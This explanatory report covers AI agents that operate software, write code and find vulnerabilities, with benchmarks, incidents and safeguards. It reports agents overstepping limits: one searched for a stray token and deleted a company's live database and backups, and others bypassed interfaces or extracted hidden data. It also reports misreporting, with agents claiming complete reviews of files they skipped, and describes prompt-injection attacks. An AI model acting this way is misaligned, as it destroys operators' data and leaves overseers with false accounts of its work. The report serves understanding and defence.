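# AI agents that operate software, write code and find vulnerabilities: capabilities, risks and the limits of sandbox testing

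## How an agent differs from a text generator

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its outputs become actions on a computer and the results of those actions return to it as new input. A language model on its own is a text generator that takes in text and returns a continuation. Agents write and run code, operate ordinary software and search programs for security flaws. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on agents in security work, the earliest from 2023, and found that researchers use "agent" for systems ranging from a single model with a tool to teams of models with planners, critics and shared memory.

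One request shows the difference. Suppose a developer types "find out why this program crashes".

A text generator works from the request and whatever the developer pasted in with it, such as an error message. It returns likely causes, such as a missing file, an empty field or the wrong version of a library. The answer may well be right, but the developer still has to open the files, run the program and try the suggestions. If a guess is wrong, the generator can't correct it until she reports the result.

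Given a one-sentence request, an agent with access to a developer's machine can run her program and read the error. Suppose the program crashes while importing a list of customers. The agent opens the code at that point, then the list, and finds a record with no date. It runs the program again without that record, and the program no longer crashes. The agent then edits the code in her files to handle missing dates, runs the tests and writes a short report.

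### The loop, step by step

The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, keeps the agent loop running. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps of this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way.

1. The harness puts together an instruction for the model. It contains the developer's request, standing rules, descriptions of the tools on offer and facts about the machine, such as the folder in which the work takes place.
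2. The model produces an output, which is either a message to the developer or a request to use a tool.
3. In the crash example the first output is a tool call, a short text in a fixed format that names a tool (here the command line) and the command to run. So far nothing has happened on the computer.
4. The harness executes the call, if the permissions allow it. The program runs and crashes.
5. The harness adds the error message to the end of the earlier text. This is the observation.
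6. The model runs again on the longer text and produces its next output, say a request to open the file that the error message names.
7. The cycle repeats until a stopping rule applies. In Codex the turn ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call.

A tool call is text until software executes it, so a permission check or a person can still block an unsafe action.

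The stopping rule is unreliable because a final message ends the loop whether or not the work is done. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which, in 68 per cent of runs, coding agents skipped files they had been told to review. In 80 per cent of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Some loops never end, which *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) traces to the lack of an effective limit on the path from a result back to the next model call. Developers therefore often add their own cap, and Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (late 2024) gives a maximum number of iterations as the usual example.

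### The parts around the model

The model only produces the next output. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, explains that the model keeps no record between calls. Everything an agent appears to remember is therefore text that the harness has put back into the model's input. The harness also selects which notes, tools and earlier results the model receives at each step.

Usage of the word "harness" varies. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses it for all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps its state and produces effects outside itself. It treats the agent's environment as separate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses another term, "scaffold", for the software that gives the model its tools.

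An agent's tools determine what actions it can take. A calendar tool can read and write appointments. A command line can start any program that the agent's user account is allowed to run, which gives the agent access to most of the machine. According to the survey by Nie and colleagues, memory can be just the text of the current prompt, but a harness can also store notes outside the prompt or keep a database that lasts between sessions. An agent looking for a bug can use such notes to avoid retesting ideas that failed.

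A permission can be a sentence in the prompt or a limit that software enforces. The instruction "do not touch the live database" works only if the model follows it, but an agent whose account has no password for the database is restricted whatever the model produces. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes settings that let a user always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. The company acknowledges that people sometimes stop paying attention to approval requests on tasks with dozens of actions, and it has added a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start. Enforced limits can also leave some tools uncovered. Codex applies its sandbox, an enclosure that restricts which files and networks a program can reach, only to its own command-line tool. According to Bolin, tools that the user connects from elsewhere need their own safeguards.

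Token limits also constrain an agent. Models read and write text in tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens that one call can hold. The prompt grows with each observation, and when it passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version of the conversation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that this kind of compression can drop safety constraints given at the start of a task, because a rule that never comes up seems irrelevant until the agent breaks it. An operator can also cap the total tokens for a task, and an agent that hits the cap may leave a repair half finished.

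The same model can answer questions in one window and run as an agent in another. Only the setup around it differs, including its tools and permissions, so a risk assessment of the model alone omits much of what determines the harm. Anthropic also argues this, noting that a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can undo the benefit of a well-trained model. The company sells the model and has an interest in spreading the responsibility, but its point holds on engineering grounds because a model cannot send email without a tool for doing so. Checking each permission separately is not enough either. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points out that individually authorised actions can cause harm in combination. For example, an agent allowed to read the payroll file and send email could email the file to a stranger.

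### When outputs become actions

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that supplies software to car rental firms. The details come from the founder, Jer Crane, as reported by Notebookcheck and Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Crane had given the agent (the Cursor coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) a routine task in a staging environment, a private area for testing code. When the agent ran into credentials that did not match, it searched unrelated files without stopping to ask, found an access token, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The token was meant for managing web domains but permitted any operation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live data and the backups on that volume.

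The OECD incident entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which has a machine-written summary, reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later restored the data, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* in Tom's Hardware.

A text generator could have suggested the same deletion, but Crane would then have had to find the token and type the command himself, and at either step he might have seen what it would destroy. With an agent, no human has to run the command, and nine seconds is too short for anyone to step in. Credentials made the damage possible, because an agent can use whatever access its account has, as well as any credentials it finds in files it can reach. That may be far more access than its operator intended.

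Feedback makes agents useful. In *Designing agentic loops*, Willison (2025) calls coding agents brute-force tools for finding solutions. They run the code they have written, correct the errors and experiment until something works. The agent at PocketOS was persistent in the same way, and it got past an obstacle when pausing would have been better. Feedback can also include text from strangers. When an agent reads an email or a web page, the contents enter its prompt, and an attacker can hide instructions there, a technique known as prompt injection. An attacker can achieve more this way when the agent has more tools.

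Some effects allow no correction afterwards. An operator can reset a test database, but a message to a customer stays sent.

### Errors over long tasks

An agent has many chances to go wrong in a long task. If a task has 32 steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all 32 succeed is 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. To complete 90 per cent of such tasks, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.7 per cent at every step.

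If the agent can retry each step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail. The probability of that is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so each step succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time. The 32-step chain then succeeds with probability 0.9975³², or about 92 per cent. The same model goes from failing most long tasks to completing most of them, because the harness lets it detect a failure and try again.

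The 92 per cent figure generously assumes that the agent notices every failure and that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. If the agent notices only half its failures, the chain succeeds about 43 per cent of the time. A second attempt is often less likely to work, because whatever broke the first may still be there. Wang and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, an early coding agent, using the now old model GPT-4. Its edits to code eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but once an edit had failed, the chance of eventual success dropped to 57.2 per cent. If retries succeed at that lower rate, the 32-step chain succeeds only about half the time.

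| Assumption | Success per step | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 95% | 19% |
| One retry, agent notices every failure | 99.75% | 92% |
| One retry, agent notices half the failures | 97.4% | 43% |
| One retry, which works 57.2% of the time | 97.9% | 50% |

Retrying is also safe only if the failed attempt had no effect. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt pays twice. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53 per cent of trials. In another, giving each request a unique label, so that the receiving service could recognise repeats, cut duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent.

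The assumption that steps are independent is the weakest, and experiments contradict it in both directions. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested agents on chains of up to 20 subtasks in a simulated web service and compared the results with predictions based on success rates for single subtasks. If the steps were independent, the pass rate on the longest chains would have been 41.4 per cent. The 19 models achieved 74.4 per cent, excluding two groups of tasks with chains that no model passed. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checked only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depended on, so an agent could skip some work and still pass. But part of it seems real, because a model that copes with the early subtasks in a given setting tends to cope with the later ones, and failures cluster.

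*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found faster decay. One of its ten models, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8 per cent of short tasks, which predicts 33.0 per cent for tasks about four times as long, but it achieved only 22.2 per cent. The paper attributes this kind of decay to errors that cause later errors. But it also reports that, for another model, the share of runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1 per cent on short tasks to 25 per cent on very long ones. Errors have little time to accumulate before the first subtask is complete, so the longer tasks may have been harder from the start.

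There is better evidence that one error makes others more likely. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted wrong answers in a model's history and saw its later accuracy fall, although the model had the knowledge and the plan it needed. It is less certain how often this happens in practice. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that something similar was behind roughly 20 per cent of failures on one set of agent tasks and 48 per cent on another, but notes that judging which steps count as correct is subjective. *The Horizon Gap* treats the assumption that errors compound independently only as a useful baseline. In its account, long runs tend either to end well or to derail completely, and nobody can yet reliably predict which.

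Wang and colleagues recount a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. No step was hard, and the evidence of the mistake was on the screen. The researchers also examined 95 failed runs of other agents. In 72 per cent of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation, which is a reason to treat the percentages with caution.

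If agents rarely act on such evidence, better error detection should help more than a slightly lower error rate. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that uses invented numbers. At each step, a run without an error has a 3 per cent chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5 per cent chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25 per cent chance per step of correcting it, about six in ten survive.

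### Security terms, and capability against propensity

The program in the crash example, which stops at a missing date, has a bug. If outsiders could submit the customer list, and a certain kind of malformed record made the program reveal other customers' data, that flaw would be a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. A configuration flaw can be as simple as a token for managing web domains that can also be used to delete databases.

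An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability. In this case, the exploit is the malformed list. Finding a vulnerability and writing a working exploit are separate tasks, and an agent may succeed at the first but fail at the second.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it. If an agent finds the flaw in the import code and only its operator learns of it, the program's maintainers have had zero days to prepare a fix. Once they know, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but every machine without the update remains exposed.

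A sandbox is an environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems. The developer could have the agent run the crashing program on a virtual machine with copied data and no network connection. This isolation can fail, because a sandbox is itself software that can be misconfigured or have vulnerabilities. Researchers test hacking ability in sandboxes, which sometimes contain a whole simulated network, called a cyber range.

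Capability is what a system can do when it tries, and propensity is how often it does it in given conditions. Suppose an evaluator tells an agent to break out of a test machine, and it succeeds in 60 of 100 runs. That measures its capability with that harness and token budget. The evaluator then gives the agent an ordinary repair job on the same machine, and it breaks out in 2 of 100 runs. That measures its propensity under those conditions, and a different prompt or an obstacle in the middle of the job could change the rate. How often an agent attempts a forbidden route doesn't show how capable it is, because a weak agent may try constantly and always fail, while a strong one may almost never try but succeed each time it does.

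Low propensities are hard to measure. If an agent stays within bounds in all 100 runs of a test, its true rate of exceeding them could still be as high as 3 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence), which would mean 300 cases in 10,000 runs of ordinary use. The PocketOS deletion proves that an agent could find a stray token and use it, but not how often this happens, because the reports do not include a count of the runs in which agents met a similar obstacle and stopped.

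Measured capability also depends on how one counts successes. Wan and colleagues ran every task five times. The 19 models solved between 85 and 92 per cent of tasks when at least one attempt had to pass, and between 42 and 86 per cent when all five did. The stricter count suits a developer whose agent changes live systems and cannot retry without consequences, while the looser one suits an attacker who can tolerate four failures for one success.

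## How agents operate software and write code

An agent can operate a program through its screen, as a person does, or through commands and programming interfaces, which let other software control the program directly. The agent loop is the same either way, and only the form of the actions and results differs.

### Screens and commands

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to enter a hotel receipt in an expenses system. Through the screen, the work goes like this.

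1. The harness takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's input.
2. The model picks out the element it needs, say the "Amount" box, and produces an action, such as a click at certain coordinates.
3. The harness performs the click with a simulated mouse.
4. The harness takes a new screenshot, in which the box should be active, and the model produces the keystrokes for the amount.
5. The cycle continues until the agent finishes, the program crashes or the agent reaches a limit on steps.

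*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement for OSWorld, a common test of desktop agents. The harness can also supply an accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons and fields on the screen.

The same agent could use a programming interface to send the expenses system one request with the amount, date and category, and get back a line of text confirming the entry. This replaces a dozen clicks, and the agent cannot click the wrong box. But many programs have no such interface, and a direct request may skip the warnings that the form shows to people.

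*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) reports failures with both approaches. In one task, the agent had to book travel on a site where a pop-up kept moving across the page. The agent found the close button in its screenshot, but the pop-up had moved by the time it clicked. In another task, agents had to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 stayed closer to the visible program and kept the spreadsheet intact, but it missed one of the approvals.

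Most agents use both code and the screen. Code, programming interfaces and files made up 78 per cent of GPT-5.5's activity, while Opus 4.7 split its activity about equally between those and the screen. Of the four models compared, MiniMax M3, a much cheaper model, switched between them most often and scored zero on 45 per cent of tasks. These figures come from one run per model, and a weak model may switch because it is already failing.

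### Full completion and partial credit

The first version of OSWorld set tasks that take a person about two minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 passes 83.5 per cent of a revised edition. The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Yuan and colleagues built 31 websites for these tasks, including email, banking and team chat, and filled them with consistent records for an invented user. In some tasks, a message arrives halfway through and changes what the agent should do. In others, the agent must ask a simulated user for missing information.

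Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. An agent gets partial credit for the checkpoints it meets, but a task counts as fully complete only if the whole job is right. Ordinary code determines most of the score by inspecting files and records, and a language model judges the remaining 11.5 per cent.

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
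| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | about $350 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | about $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | about $195 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | about $50 |

The last column divides the cost per task by the completion rate. This understates the cost of using the cheap model, because it leaves out the work of finding the one attempt in 22 that succeeded.

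Partial credit is a poor guide to whether a job is done. If a completed task earns full marks, Opus 4.8 averaged about 43 per cent on the tasks it did not complete ((54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) = 0.43), and GPT-5.5 averaged 42 per cent on those it did not complete. Opus 4.8 therefore leads almost entirely because it finishes more tasks. The difference between a partly finished task and a completed one matters to an employer, because an expense claim with the right receipts but the wrong account code still has to be corrected.

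The agents usually failed because they dropped requirements, missed messages, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted work without checking it. They rarely failed at clicking or coding. They spent less than 7 per cent of their activity on recovering from and repairing errors, which fits the earlier finding that agents seldom act on evidence of a mistake. The agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes. Developers have released stronger models since June 2026, so completion rates are probably higher now.

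### The coding loop

Agents are better suited to programming than to office work because code is text that they can manipulate with commands, and tests quickly show whether a change works. A coding agent usually proceeds as follows.

1. It reads the repository, the folder that holds a project's code and history. A large repository does not fit in the context window, so the agent searches for relevant names and opens only some of the files.
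2. It edits one or more files.
3. It runs the tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results.
4. It reads the errors.
5. It revises the code and runs the tests again. When they pass, it hands over the changes, often as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

The loop depends on the quality of the tests. In the earlier customer-list example, an agent could stop the crash by filling in today's date wherever a date is missing. A test that checks only for crashes would pass, but the company's records would contain false dates.

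*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case of agents rewriting software that had very good tests. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. In May 2026, agents running a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed the move in 11 days.

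Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent wrote the Rust version of a file. Two others, which saw only the changes, had to find faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once. None of the code worked at first, so further loops fixed the compiler errors and then the failing tests. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. When agents began to write long comments defending their workarounds, he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, rather than correcting the code by hand.

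Bun's tests are in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the new code. On one Linux system they made 1.39 million checks, but they still missed 19 known regressions, which are things that worked before and no longer did. In one case, the old code did some necessary work inside a check built into the program, and Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive. The fault was easy to miss because the developers' version worked. Bun reports that the team has fixed all 19 regressions and that the new version also removes 128 bugs found in the old one.

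The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the port would otherwise have taken three engineers a year, but he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model. Willison (2026) provides some outside evidence that the port is in real use. He searched his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found a version number of Bun that was not yet on general release. Most projects could not repeat the exercise, because few have a million checks. A translation can also be compared with the original program, which is not possible for a new feature.

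### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Length means the time a human expert needs for the task, not how long the agent runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, called the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time.

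METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent attempts each one six times, and reviewers look for cheating, which can distort the result. METR then fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

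p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls with length.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, h was 2 hours 17 minutes. The 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post that cites METR's report. These two figures give b ≈ 0.81. The curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete about 27 per cent of eight-hour tasks and that its 99 per cent horizon would be roughly half a minute. METR does not publish a 99 per cent figure because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one, so the half minute is only a rough indication of how fast the horizon shrinks when an operator needs reliability.

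A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks with different success rates. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with that last group.

The suite cannot measure the time horizon of an agent that completes nearly every task in it. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

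METR published newer measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The post adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which repeats reporting from MIT Technology Review. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for two third-hand claims, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

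An agent with a horizon of a week could not necessarily replace an employee for a week. METR points out that its human testers come to each task without background, so someone who knows the project would be faster. Its tasks are also tidier than most work, and agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His objection is stronger against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements, which METR does not present as covering all work.

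Yuan and colleagues add evidence that the time a task takes a person is an incomplete guide to how hard it is for an agent. Among tasks that a skilled person finishes in under 30 minutes, only 11 per cent were easy for agents (an average partial score above 70 per cent), while 44 per cent were hard (below 30 per cent). For example, a person can close a moving pop-up without thinking, but an agent may find it difficult.

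### Instructions hidden in content

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because agents need to follow some of the instructions they find in emails, web pages and other content to do ordinary work. In the spreadsheet task in OSWorld 2.0, a chat message that arrived midway overrode an earlier purchasing rule, and an agent that ignored the message got the task wrong. The agent has to work out who is entitled to give it instructions, and an attacker can pretend to be one of those people.

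When Anthropic began a trial of its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in August 2025, it published results for 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without added safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. Anthropic ran these tests itself on a model that is now old, and newer models may resist better. But even at a low success rate, repeated attacks are likely to succeed eventually. At 11.2 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten independent attacks would succeed is about 70 per cent (1 − 0.888¹⁰ ≈ 0.70).

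Filters and training reduce how often an attack works, and the agent's permissions determine how much damage a successful one can do. An agent that reads strangers' emails but has no way to send data out cannot leak anything. If it needs both abilities, the operator can require approval for each outgoing message.

### Permissions wider than the task

Yuan and colleagues examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The agents extracted hidden data from inside an application in about 14 per cent of tasks and bypassed the interface meant for the user in about 33 per cent. They tended to do this after meeting an obstacle, when a careful assistant would have stopped to ask.

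Some of these shortcuts may be harmless, because a command is often a sensible substitute for a click. But they can be dangerous, because many rules exist only in the interface. If an expenses form refuses claims above $500 but the system behind it accepts any amount, an agent that writes to the system directly can exceed the limit.

The remedy is to enforce the rule in the system itself, whichever route a request takes. An operator can also give the agent its own account, with access only to what the task needs and credentials that expire when the task ends. With a token limited to its intended purpose, the agent at PocketOS would have received an error message instead of deleting the database.

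### Destructive mistakes

About two minutes into Sumner's first full run, one agent set aside the uncommitted changes in the shared copy of the code, another restored them, and then an agent discarded all uncommitted work. These commands are normal for a programmer working alone, but here they disrupted every other agent's work.

Sumner first had the agents' instructions forbid such commands, then split the work among four copies of the code with 16 agents each. Later, some of Bun's stress tests threatened to exhaust the machine's resources. He decided that this needed stronger isolation than a request to the agents, so he had the operating system cap memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

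In OSWorld 2.0, an agent noticed that it had about 398 megabytes of disk space left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. Another agent published a project with a secret access key in one of its files. Deleting the audio would free the disk space, but the key's owner has to cancel the key because anyone who has copied it could still use it.

Having the agent work on a disposable copy limits most of this damage, as does keeping a version history that it cannot rewrite. Backups help only if the agent cannot reach them with its credentials, as it could at PocketOS. An automatic scan for keys before anything leaves the machine is an easy safeguard against leaks.

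### Code produced faster than people can review it

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3.

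AI may have caused only part of that. The researchers attributed a factor of about 1.5 to AI after comparing each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The company paid for unlimited use and had many new repositories, where the gains were largest, so He and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry.

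The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that humans reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which they left written comments fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from 11 per cent of the original total to 32 per cent of a total 3.1 times as large.

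Evidence is mixed on whether AI-written changes take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but the pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging. Overloaded reviewers could explain that delay even if the code was no worse.

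The data showed no sharp drop in code quality. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. But developers reverse a faulty change only when somebody notices the fault. Code with a security flaw can pass its tests and work normally for every honest user, so nobody has a reason to reverse it until someone looks for the flaw.

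Automated reviewers can catch some of these flaws. In the Bun port, they found memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, as well as for output, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. A company could then reserve its human reviewers for the parts that handle passwords, payments and permissions.

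## How agents find and confirm software vulnerabilities

An agent looking for vulnerabilities uses the same loop and tools as an agent writing code, but it tries to make a program do something the program's owner did not permit. It finds suspected flaws quickly, but many of them turn out not to be real. How useful its reports are therefore depends on how well a person or the agent itself checks each suspected flaw before asking a maintainer (someone who looks after the software) to fix it.

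### From a target to a checked patch

The customer-list import program described earlier leaks other customers' data when it receives a certain malformed record. Suppose its owner asks an agent to check it for vulnerabilities.

The agent cannot read the whole repository at once, so it has to choose a target. Code that handles input from outsiders is a good place to start, since they can reach any flaw there. The agent reads the import code and follows a record through it. It finds that the code uses a number from the record without checking it, and hypothesizes that a false number could make the program return somebody else's data. However, another part of the program may reject such records earlier.

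To test a suspected flaw, the agent runs the program in a sandbox with invented customers. It can use a debugger, which pauses the program and shows the contents of its memory, and a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program when it touches memory it should not. If a test record brings back another invented customer's details, the agent has a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real. A crash is weaker evidence, because a program can crash without giving an outsider anything useful.

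Agents often fail to produce a proof even when a flaw exists, so a missing proof is weak evidence that code is safe. In *SELFOP*, Ullah, Kaya and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on known vulnerabilities in real software, and it produced a working proof for 49 per cent of them. After the agent revised its own task instructions using results from fewer than 200 training tasks, its success rate rose to 67.5 per cent with the same model and harness.

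The next step is to identify duplicates. Several malformed records may trigger one flaw, and agents working in parallel may each report it, so someone has to group the findings by cause and compare them with existing fixes. Other people may also be looking at the same code. According to VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, the security firm AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the US standards institute NIST and two universities, reports that in October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks.

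Such collisions weaken coordinated disclosure, in which a finder reports a flaw privately to the maintainer and commonly allows 90 days for a fix before publishing the details. The delay protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Linux kernel maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

A patch should remove the cause of the flaw without breaking the program. A patch that rejects only the exact record used in the proof would block the proof and pass the ordinary tests, but a slightly different record would still leak data. Checking a patch therefore means trying variations of the record and comparing the code change with the cause of the flaw. People also write incomplete patches. Lbath and colleagues cite a study, from before language models did this work, in which about 7 per cent of 4,080 security fixes did not fully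 remove the vulnerability. A second agent can check the first one's patch, but on one benchmark of real fixes a language model agreed with a careful human reader in only 85 per cent of cases.

### Fuzzing and static analysis

Programmers automated parts of this search long before language models. A fuzzer feeds a program many generated inputs, such as millions of altered customer lists, and records which ones make it fail. Each crash is recorded with the input that caused it, so there is little doubt that something went wrong. But a fuzzer detects only the failures it has a check for. If it checks only for crashes, it will miss a program that returns the wrong customer's data without crashing. Random changes may also never produce the rare combination of inputs that triggers a flaw.

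Static analysis examines code without running it. An analyser can trace the paths a customer record might take through the program and flag each one that lacks a check. It covers code that no test executes, but it often cannot determine which paths can occur in practice, so it raises many false alarms.

An agent can read comments and documentation, infer what the code is supposed to do and look for a specific way it fails to do that. It is far slower per input than a fuzzer, and its reasoning can be wrong. The two methods work well together, and the security agents that Nie and colleagues surveyed use static analysers, fuzzers and debuggers as tools. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 debuggers and fuzzers in testing, and that the model found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source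 libraries. In other systems, a fuzzer runs the search and a language model only writes its inputs.

When a system combines a model with other tools, it can be hard to tell which part is responsible for its results. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) put a very small model of 1.2 billion parameters into a pipeline with pattern matching, a hand-made collection of attack inputs and a sanitizer. The pipeline found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted in a test program. Without the hand-made parts, the same model caused a crash for none of the nine and named the right line of code for two. The result is a reason not to treat a system's score as a measure of its model, although the test used a single target, which the hand-made parts may have suited unusually well.

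### Why a suspicion needs proof

Vulnerabilities are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false reports. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code), of which 20 are vulnerable. If a detector flags 90 per cent of the vulnerable functions and 1 per cent of the others, it produces 18 correct reports and about 100 false ones (1 per cent of 9,980). Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 18 / 118, or about 15 per cent.

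In general, if a share s of the functions are flawed, the detector catches a share r of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

precision = rs / (rs + f(1 − s))

The detector is right about 99 per cent of the sound functions, but there are 499 sound functions for every flawed one.

If a check then keeps 90 per cent of the true reports and rejects 99 per cent of the false ones, about 16 true reports and one false report remain, and precision rises to about 94 per cent. If a maintainer needs an hour to assess each report, the assessment time per real flaw falls from six and a half hours to just over one. But the check discards about two real flaws, in addition to the two that the detector missed.

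The same tools do worse on code that people have already searched thoroughly. These are the figures when only two flaws are left among the 10,000 functions.

| Flaws in 10,000 functions | Stage | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Detector only | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 20 | Detector and check | 16.2 | 1.0 | 94% |
| 2 | Detector only | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% |
| 2 | Detector and check | 1.6 | 1.0 | 62% |

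The arithmetic holds only if the check does not repeat the detector's mistakes. A model that rereads its own argument may accept it again for the same bad reason. Running the program is a better check because the result does not depend on the model's reasoning.

### How much agents do alone

Claims about these systems are hard to compare because one company may count suspicious lines of code while another may count fixes that maintainers accepted. Lbath and colleagues therefore rate each published result for autonomy, based on how much of the task a human still does, and for correctness, based on how often the results turn out to be right.

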